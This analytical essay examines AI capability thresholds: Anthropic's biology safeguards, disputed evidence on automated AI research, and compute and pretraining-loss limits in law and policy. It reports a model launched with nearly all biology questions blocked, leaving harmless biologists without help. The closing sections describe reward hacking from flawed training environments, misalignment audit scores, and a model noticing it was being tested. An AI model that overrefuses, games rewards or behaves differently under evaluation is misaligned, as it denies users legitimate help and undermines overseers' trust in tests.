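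The main reply to the critics is that a company doesn't need to know exactly what "meaningfully" means if it adds safeguards whenever a model might be over the line. In 2025 the three companies used their discretion to choose the stricter grade, although safeguards cost money and annoy some users. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for classifying its agent as High without definitive evidence.

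Precaution works well for models that everyone agrees are near the threshold, but someone still has to decide when there is enough doubt to apply it. OpenAI described its earlier models as on the cusp and did not treat them as High. Anthropic did not extend ASL-3 to Sonnet 4, despite the model's middling results on the virology tasks. Both companies had to judge whether a model was close enough to the threshold to worry about, rather than whether it was dangerous, and their definitions don't settle either question.

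Precaution can also have serious drawbacks. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because dangerous work can look like ordinary research. This let it release the model for other uses, but biologists with harmless questions could no longer get its help. The safeguards were much broader than a grade below CB-2 might suggest, which supports the view that the grade matters less than the response to it.

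But a strict label does not protect anyone if the safeguards are missing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to Anthropic's disclosure, in its August 2026 report, that it had left these filters off for contractors' conversations for eleven months. Contractors are probably less likely than the general public to carry out attacks, but the grade of the models they used did not prevent the gap.

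The stricter response also becomes harder to carry out at higher levels. Anthropic found the ASL-3 safeguards feasible at a reasonable cost, but warned that one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for later levels alone. For CB-2, it recommends that the whole industry adopt security close to the fourth of the five levels defined by the research institute RAND. Anthropic itself plans only to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to help governments prepare for the most worrying threats. In 2025, when it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for known weapons, it treated the model as if it had. In 2026, when it was uncertain whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed CB-2, which carries much more demanding recommendations, it placed the model below the threshold.

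## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Over nine months in 2026, Anthropic went from finding its threshold for AI that does AI research clearly unmet to finding it met. Its models improved a great deal in that time, but Anthropic also rewrote the definition, used different evidence, and began to assess the pace of its whole research effort as well as individual models.

Anthropic considers this threshold important because AI systems that did much of the work of improving AI could speed up progress so much that the other dangers in its policy, including new biological weapons, would develop very quickly.

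### Sixteen opinions on Claude Opus 4.6

From March 2025 Anthropic had two thresholds for AI research, one for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher and one for models that could dramatically accelerate progress. Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026, scored so close to the top of most of the automated tests that they could no longer measure how capable it was. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still described the model as "far from being able to fully automate" research in AI and other key fields, and rated the risk very low.

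That finding rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could directly replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and surrounding software. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

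Five of the 16 did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR thought it more accurate to say that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not say.

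METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, and found no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. The procedure could still bias the result. If four people had misread the question, and two answered too high and two too low, Anthropic would have corrected only the high answers. The Texas court made a similar mistake with Bobby Moore's IQ when it looked for reasons to discard the lower end of his range but not the upper end.

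A more serious problem was that the lowest answer, "below 50%", covered too wide a range. Someone who thought the chance was 1% had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 49%. If wrongly clearing a model is nine times as bad as wrongly restricting it, Anthropic should restrict the model whenever the chance is above 10%. Fifteen answers of "below 50%" do not show whether the staff put the chance above or below 10%.

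METR also criticised the survey's wording. The title named the safeguards level that the answers would help rule in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Both could have nudged people towards low answers. METR also doubted that staff could answer accurately. In its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had actually taken 19% longer.

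Sixteen people is also a very small sample. If it were random, the share of all research staff who would at first have chosen a higher answer could be from about 14% to 56%.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because AI can speed up research without fully replacing any researcher. METR gave the example of AI systems that write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the direction. This would not be full automation, but progress might be several times faster. METR also wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early proxy for dangerous research in other fields, such as biology.

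METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied substantially on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous science. This is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but a company deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have months of public use to draw on.

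METR suggested that Anthropic let people choose an answer such as "<1% chance" or enter any percentage. It also suggested surveying more people, wording the questions neutrally, and reporting how long each person had used the model. Anthropic could also track measures that might give earlier warning, such as how efficiently algorithms use computing power and how much the company spends on different inputs to research.

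### From one junior researcher to the whole research staff

Anthropic reworded the threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July version no longer mentions entry-level researchers. Anthropic now considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost of employing them. A model that could replace every junior researcher but no senior one might have met the 2025 threshold but would not meet this condition.

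Acceleration can also meet the threshold. Anthropic must "observe or expect" that AI capabilities are improving at double the baseline rate. One baseline is the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and the other is the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

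The July revision clarified that AI does not meet the threshold if it only offsets the growing difficulty of AI research. Suppose progress would fall to half its old rate without AI help but stays the same with it. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been, but Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the two effects might go on cancelling each other out. The threshold is supposed to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which better AI leads to still better AI at an increasing pace. Anthropic acknowledges that this has been difficult to turn into a test.

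In Anthropic's example of the doubling, a company normally trains with three times as much computing power each year as the year before, and its algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these increase "effective" scale ninefold. At twice that rate of progress, the company fits two such years into one, and effective scale grows 81-fold (9 × 9).

Doubling progress is much harder than doubling what each researcher gets done, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Applying her reasoning to Anthropic's numbers, if computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms must become 81 ÷ 3 = 27 times as efficient in the year. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, this is three normal years of algorithmic progress. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally,

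rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

so tripling the rate with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour. If AI only quadrupled the effective labour, algorithmic progress would double and total progress would rise by half, to 1.5 times the baseline. Staff could therefore feel that AI had transformed their work long before the company reached the threshold.

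Cotra's own range is four to nine times as much labour at the start, rising to perhaps ten as easier discoveries run out. Anthropic staff informally estimated that internal models made them about twelve times as productive. The two figures are close, but METR had warned against relying on such self-reports.

### How AECI becomes a multiple

To measure the pace of progress, Anthropic uses AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmark results into one score. Indexes of this kind estimate the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, typically with a formula such as

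expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*A* − *D*)))

where *A* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *k* is how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because the formula separates ability from difficulty, researchers can compare models that took different tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap. They can also add harder benchmarks when models saturate the old ones.

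If the scores of successive models lie roughly along a straight line over time, the slope of that line is the pace of progress. The acceleration is then

multiple = recent slope / baseline slope

In the August 2026 risk report, according to thezvi, Anthropic treated a gain of 1.5 AECI points as about a month of progress, which would be 18 points a year. With a baseline of 9 points a year, the multiple would be 2 and the pace condition would be met, but a baseline of 9.14 would lower the multiple to 1.97, which is too low. A baseline of 8 gives 2.25 and a baseline of 10 gives 1.8. These baselines are illustrative, but they show how much the result depends on a line fitted to old models.

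The estimated multiple also depends on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 once it included recent models that Anthropic had used internally but not released. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with no lasting change of pace.

The policy's wording does not fully settle which period should be the baseline. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that in August Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up of 2025. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) gives reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful answers, as one reason that progress became easier. If the pace was 9 points a year in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 18 in 2026, then it has doubled since 2024.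 But if 2025 counts as extended progress without significant help from AI, it becomes the baseline because it is the fastest such period, and the 2026 pace is only 1.3 times as high.

Even the choice of scale affects the answer. In Stevens's terms, a ratio of slopes needs an interval scale, on which every point represents the same amount. Changing the scale's unit or zero point leaves the ratio the same, but stretching the scale unevenly changes it. If a company's models score 100, 110 and 130 at yearly intervals, the pace has doubled from 10 points a year to 20. Squaring the scores would keep the models in the same order but change the multiple from 2 to 2.29, and taking logarithms instead would change it to 1.75. The formula behind the index gives its points a definite meaning, but this does not guarantee that a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress towards automating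 research as a point lower down.

Benchmarks are a proxy, because most set well-specified tasks with answers a computer can check. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish an upper limit to its abilities. But on a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. A research group also needs that kind of judgement, and AECI may barely measure it.

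### What "below 2" concealed

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering models up to 15 July. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated automated research "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before, because even the best task-based tests had saturated. It now relied more on signs of the pace of research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported the public finding that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

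The private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, though it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

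In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the baseline rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis widened the interval to between 1.1 and 2.9. The table converts these figures into the time the same progress would have taken at the baseline rate, and applies them to Anthropic's example of a company whose effective scale normally grows ninefold.

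| Multiple | Baseline progress made in a year | Growth in effective scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 13.2 months | 11 times |
| 1.5 | 18 months | 27 times |
| 1.9 | 22.8 months | 65 times |
| 1.97 | 23.6 months | 76 times |
| 2 | 24 months | 81 times |
| 2.8 | 33.6 months | 470 times |
| 2.9 | 34.8 months | 585 times |

At a factor of 1.97, a year's progress falls about eleven days short of two baseline years, compared with nearly eleven months at a factor of 1.1. Both factors are "less than 2", so a reader of the public report could not tell whether Anthropic was close to the threshold or had barely begun to accelerate. Cox found the same range compression in risk matrices, and in this case Anthropic had a more exact figure available.

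The difference between 1.97 and 2 is also tiny compared with the uncertainty. If METR's intervals are 95% intervals and the errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true multiple was above 2 is about 40% with either interval. A crossing is then less likely than not, which is also what most of the researchers answered. But someone who thinks that missing a real crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm would act at a 10% chance, and so would treat the threshold as crossed. The actual threshold also has conditions about cause and continued acceleration, which make a crossing somewhat less likely.

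Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She pointed out that capabilities had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. Her conclusion is compatible with the researchers' leaning, because she was considering the autumn and they were considering mid-July.

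The labels changed more than the estimates did. In August the public learned that Anthropic's research was not yet twice as fast, and the figure behind that label was 1.97. In November Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's finding that the company was developing AI "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, and METR's figure was 1.9. The two figures measure somewhat different things, but the later one was slightly smaller, which readers could not have known from the labels alone.

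### Was AI the cause?

A doubling counts only if automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic uses AI heavily. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Code merged per engineer stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 and then began to climb.

But the amount of code is an indirect measure of research progress. Engineers who can get code with little effort may ask for tools they would not have bothered to write themselves, and those tools may do little to improve the next model. Claude's share of the code could rise from 80% to 95% without a change in the pace of progress.

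The requirement that the doubling be "substantially attributable" to automation is harder to apply when one cause starts an acceleration and another sustains it. Anthropic thought that other factors had begun the speed-up in 2025, but that its AI models had become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace into 2026. Suppose a new training method doubles the pace for a year. Its easy gains then run out, but AI systems doing research find enough further improvements to maintain the pace. The training method caused the rise, while AI kept the pace from falling back. The requirement could refer to the cause of either.

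According to Cotra's account of METR's assessment, progress was still faster in the autumn of 2026, and AI automation probably accounted for the large majority of the increase. METR had seen internal data, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. The threshold requires only that AI's contribution be plausible, not proven, so there was a reasonable case that Anthropic met this condition. But "plausible" has no stated probability, and someone who reads it as a 20% chance will find the condition met much sooner than someone who reads it as a 50% chance.

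### The system card and the prospectus

In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus, which a company must publish before selling shares to the public. Prospectuses must describe business risks, and this one included the threshold for automated research. Anthropic revised that passage twice in about two weeks. Zinner compared the versions with each other and with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had just released.

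| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Prospectus | No current model designated as exceeding the threshold |
| 2 November | First amendment | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it |
| 9 November | System card | Mythos 5.2 does not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met it |

In the last of these, Anthropic said the finding rested on "what we expect from future models" and on how fast it was progressing overall, not on the abilities of its existing models. Someone who read only the system card would therefore have had the opposite impression from someone who read the prospectus a day later.

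Both statements can be true, because they are about different things. The system card concerns one model, Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic thought did not seem close to replacing the company's whole research staff. METR (2026), which had tested the model in September, also thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, although it was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. The prospectus concerns the company's rate of progress, including expected progress.

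Because the policy says "expect," Anthropic can make this finding before it has observed the progress. Britain's Mental Deficiency Act also required doctors to make a forecast when certifying a child. They had to say whether the child would be "permanently" unable to benefit from ordinary teaching. But a doctor's forecast could justify years of detention, whereas Anthropic's forecast mainly obliges Anthropic itself to do more.

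Mowshowitz (2026) did not accept the system card's judgement, and in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* he headed his discussion of it "We Are Being Gaslit Here". The card at least needed to make clear that its finding was about Mythos 5.2 and not the company, since METR had published its estimate of 1.9 only four days earlier. Anthropic did say in the card that it planned to publish more on acceleration soon.

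### What the finding triggered

Crossing the threshold does not automatically stop Anthropic from training or releasing models. The policy lists measures that Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do. It will fund ambitious research into protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers. It will log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It will also test its models' behaviour systematically and try to make its own staff better at finding jailbreaks than all the outside participants in its reward programmes combined.

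These plans address a danger that Anthropic described to investors. As AI does more of the company's work, the company could lose track of parts of it. An engineer who supervises AI systems that write a thousand pieces of code a week can't explain each one to a colleague, as they could if they wrote ten a week themselves.

The recommendations for the industry are much stricter. A developer at this level should be able to argue strongly that neither its most powerful insiders, including its chief executive, nor thieves backed by leading states could misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards unilaterally.

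Two further commitments depend on the term "highly capable", which Anthropic applies to a model that crosses the threshold for automated research. One requires at least one outside organisation to review an almost complete version of a risk report if the report covers such a model and redactions prevent the public from judging its conclusions. But Anthropic's finding in November was about the company's progress and named no model. If no current model has crossed the threshold, it is unclear whether the review requirement already applies. METR had reviewed the August report anyway.

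The other commitment depends on competitors, and it also covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. It must also delay if all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments for safety and it has not yet matched them. The first condition is hard to meet when several companies are at a similar stage, and the second is not met if even one relevant competitor can't make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic may therefore cross the threshold without either commitment taking effect.

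As of 12 November, two days after the finding, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company told investors that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold, and that further reports would follow. Its policy requires a risk report every three to six months, so the next one is due by mid-February 2027.

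### Warning early, on evidence few can see

The case for acting on forecasts is that the available measurements arrive late. A model's benchmark scores reflect research that finished months earlier, and Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence came from "lagging indicators". In the amendment of 2 November, it also admitted that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

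Measuring a change in the pace of progress takes time even when the scores are up to date. Suppose a company finishes a model every two months, each score lies about three points off the trend, and the baseline is known to be 9 points a year. After six models, the estimated multiple has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.9, so a true doubling could be measured as anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the baseline. Waiting for three more models cuts the margin to about ±0.5 but takes another six months, and at double the pace the company makes as much progress in that time as it used to make in a year. If security projects also take a year, a company that waits for a clear measurement before starting them will finish too late.

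Acting too early would probably do much less harm than acting too late, because better logs, stronger security and more careful tests would be useful even if progress slowed. If so, it is right to declare the threshold met even when the probability that it has been met is fairly low.

Forecasts can still be badly wrong, even when they come from experts who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Both underestimated the speed-up, which supports acting early. In its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) examined whether AI had dramatically accelerated research at Anthropic, but stressed that it was not verifying compliance with any particular threshold.

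The main objection to the November finding is that outsiders cannot check the forecast behind it. Anthropic has not told investors which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR had unusually wide access to internal data and could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material included forecasts for future models and an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress.

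Anthropic said it made the redactions because the confidential details "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could bring about the danger that the threshold is meant to help detect. The reason is also convenient for a company with competitors, and the public cannot tell which passages Anthropic removed for safety and which for commercial advantage.

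Giving an independent reviewer access to the private evidence partly solves this problem. In the spring, Anthropic had a general right to veto METR's review of the February report, but did not use it. The terms for the November reviews were clearly better. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. However, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. A different reviewer might therefore reach a different conclusion, and other researchers can't check which is right. Mowshowitz endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full report.

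Secrecy also makes the warning less persuasive. A minister asked to slow down an industry will want to know how large the expected acceleration is and how certain that estimate is. Anthropic could publish the multiple it expects, with a range and a date, without describing how its researchers work. It has already allowed METR to publish the figure of 1.97, from which competitors can learn how fast Anthropic is moving but not how to catch up.

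## Training-compute limits and other single-number lines

Anthropic's threshold for automated research describes something that matters, but people can disagree for months about whether a company has crossed it. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have instead drawn a sharp line on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Like an IQ limit of 70, such a line gives a definite answer in nearly every case, but that answer can be wrong.

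### Counting the operations

A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A language model learns from text that its developer has cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives a simple estimate:

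training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

Another method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved

If 16,000 chips each have a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40% of that in practice, they need about 69 days to do 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Anyone who knows the number of chips and the dates of the training run can therefore check an estimate based on parameters and tokens.

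### The lines in law

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious, large-scale harm. Its developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

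The developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model's particular characteristics make it an exception, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute limit, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, based on other evidence such as benchmark results and the number of users. Evidence beyond the compute figure can therefore change a model's classification in either direction, whereas Florida's IQ limit excluded evidence beyond the score.

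In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission asks for compute estimates accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ operations may therefore have used anything from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵. If the reported figure is between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵, the model could be on either side of the 10²⁵ line.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law has no procedure for rebutting the label or for applying it to a model below the line. A state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier-AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and New York's uses 10²⁶ as well.

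The same figure appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to tell the federal government about models above it. The order set a much lower line, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Its drafters evidently thought that the danger depended on what a model learned as well as on how much computing its training took. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

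Even an exact number needs a definition of what to count. SB 53 counts the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. The Commission's guidelines also count the computing used to generate artificial training data, which SB 53 does not mention. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations on the original run, 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning and another 2 × 10²⁵ on having an older model write examples for the new one. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ with the examples and 9 × 10²⁵ without them, so whether the model is over California's line depends on whether the examples count.

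### Frontier models below the line

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post that cites a clarification by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish. A reply to the post points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. California's definition may therefore include Anthropic's strongest models, but it misses others that were among the best in the world when they were released.

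Compute can also overstate a model's importance. Llama 3.1's training compute is almost four times the EU's threshold, although many later models are far more capable.

The main reason for these mismatches is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years

compute needed = original compute / *g*^*t*

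The research group Epoch AI estimates the yearly gain at about threefold, with a range of twofold to sixfold. The table applies these rates to an ability that at first takes 10²⁶ operations.

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 40 months |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |

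If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, it falls by a factor of 36 in two years, so a fixed compute threshold becomes more lenient each year. A model that would have been well over California's line can be trained two years later using less compute than even the EU's line. A developer that stays just under 10²⁶ operations can build a model that would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁷ two years earlier.

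This drift matters much more than the 30% error in the estimates, because a sixfold yearly gain reaches 30% in less than two months.

Lawmakers could keep lowering the line. Anthropic has been calling since June 2026 for 10²⁵ instead of 10²⁶, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. At sixfold a year, that would offset about 15 months of progress. But not every developer has the latest methods, so a lower line would also include more models that took a lot of computing to train but achieve very little.

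Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, instead define the frontier by comparison, as systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. This definition never goes out of date, but applying it requires measuring performance. A model can also leave the category after a year even though it is just as able to help someone build a weapon as before.

A model can also improve after training if it uses more computing power for each answer. In January 2025, as companies were turning to models that reason at length before they reply, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that this shift undermined laws based on the scale of pretraining. A user who lets a model work on a problem for an hour instead of a minute may get a much better answer, but the model's training compute stays the same.

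### A line on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure that reflects efficiency gains. In pretraining, the first main stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Pretraining loss measures how well the model does this before the second stage, reinforcement learning, begins. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

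loss = average of −ln(*p*)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one-half has a loss of about 0.69, and a perfect predictor has a loss of 0. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

OpenAI measures loss on its internal source code, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

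Pachocki suggested that each company adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. A company would promise not to go below a given loss until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. A single loss figure covers a broad range of abilities and saturates more slowly than most benchmarks. Developers can also measure it before they begin reinforcement learning, so they might be able to use it to anticipate abilities that nobody has tested for.

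Such a limit could soon matter. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, and 机器之心 reports that an unreleased model had reached 0.732 by November. At the 2026 pace, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about eleven weeks later.

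However, nobody knows in advance what a model will be able to do at a loss of 0.70. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A limit of 0.70 would be precise, but choosing it over 0.72 would be largely a guess.

A common limit would also need a common unit. If a model's losses on a passage add up to 800 and its developer cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens, the average loss is 0.80. If another developer uses longer tokens and cuts the same passage into 800, a model that predicts it equally well has an average loss of 1.00. That difference is nearly as large as OpenAI's whole improvement since GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for a change in the company's tokenization after GPT-4.

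Measuring loss per character would remove this problem, but companies also test on different texts. Kaplan therefore compares only the shapes of the two companies' curves, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Companies could agree on one test text, but they would have to keep it out of their training data, because a model trained on the text would predict it too well.

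### Similar loss, different ability

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December and published the losses of Anthropic's models. He called loss an excellent research tool but gave three drawbacks of using it as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect progress from reinforcement learning, developers can very easily make it look worse, and a limit on it could lead them to build models in a more dangerous way.

His evidence for the missed progress is a comparison of loss with AECI, Anthropic's index of benchmark results. 机器之心 gives these figures. The two companies measure loss in different units, so losses can be compared only within each company.

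| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 AECI points apart, more than three times the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and the much stronger model that Anthropic was using internally in November. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher, as 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) also points out.

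AECI is a biased measure of which model was more dangerous, because many benchmarks reward the step-by-step problem-solving that OpenAI trained o3 to do, and GPT-4.5 may have had strengths that they don't measure. But a 22-point gap at nearly the same loss is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

More recent data are more favorable to Pachocki's proposal. 机器之心 gives both loss and AECI for seven Claude models from 2026, including three unreleased ones. In 20 of the 21 pairs, the model with the lower loss has the higher AECI, and the one exception involves a difference of only 1.6 points. Loss can evidently rank one company's models well while the company is improving both stages of training. But this is weak evidence about what would happen under a limit on loss, because the limit would give the company a reason to stop improving the first stage and rely on the second.

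The relation between loss and ability can also change over time. OpenAI's loss fell about seven times faster in 2026, but 机器之心 reports that growth in the company's scores on the capabilities index did not speed up nearly as much. A regulator who used the older data to estimate ability from loss would now get the wrong answer.

### How a limit could change what developers do

Kaplan's argument about manipulation is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Near the end of pretraining, developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the model, which lowers the loss. A company under a limit could skip some of these adjustments and recover the lost ability during reinforcement learning. It could also add other training goals or use a method other than next-token prediction. Customers don't choose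 a model for its loss, so a higher loss wouldn't hurt sales.

A company that wanted a worse score on a general capability index would have to make its product worse or lie about the results. Kaplan thinks auditors could detect such a lie more easily than a subtle change to pretraining. This is a good argument against relying on loss alone, though a company could also choose weak settings when testing a finished model.

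The remaining drawback Kaplan describes is a safety risk. A company that cannot improve pretraining might instead train a smaller model much harder with rewards. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, each a task with a rule for awarding points, and Kaplan says flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If a rule is wrong, intensive training can teach the model to pursue points instead of doing what people want.

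He supported this with an automated audit of four models that went through the later stages of training together. The scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The models with larger and stronger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan called the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to notice that it was being tested.

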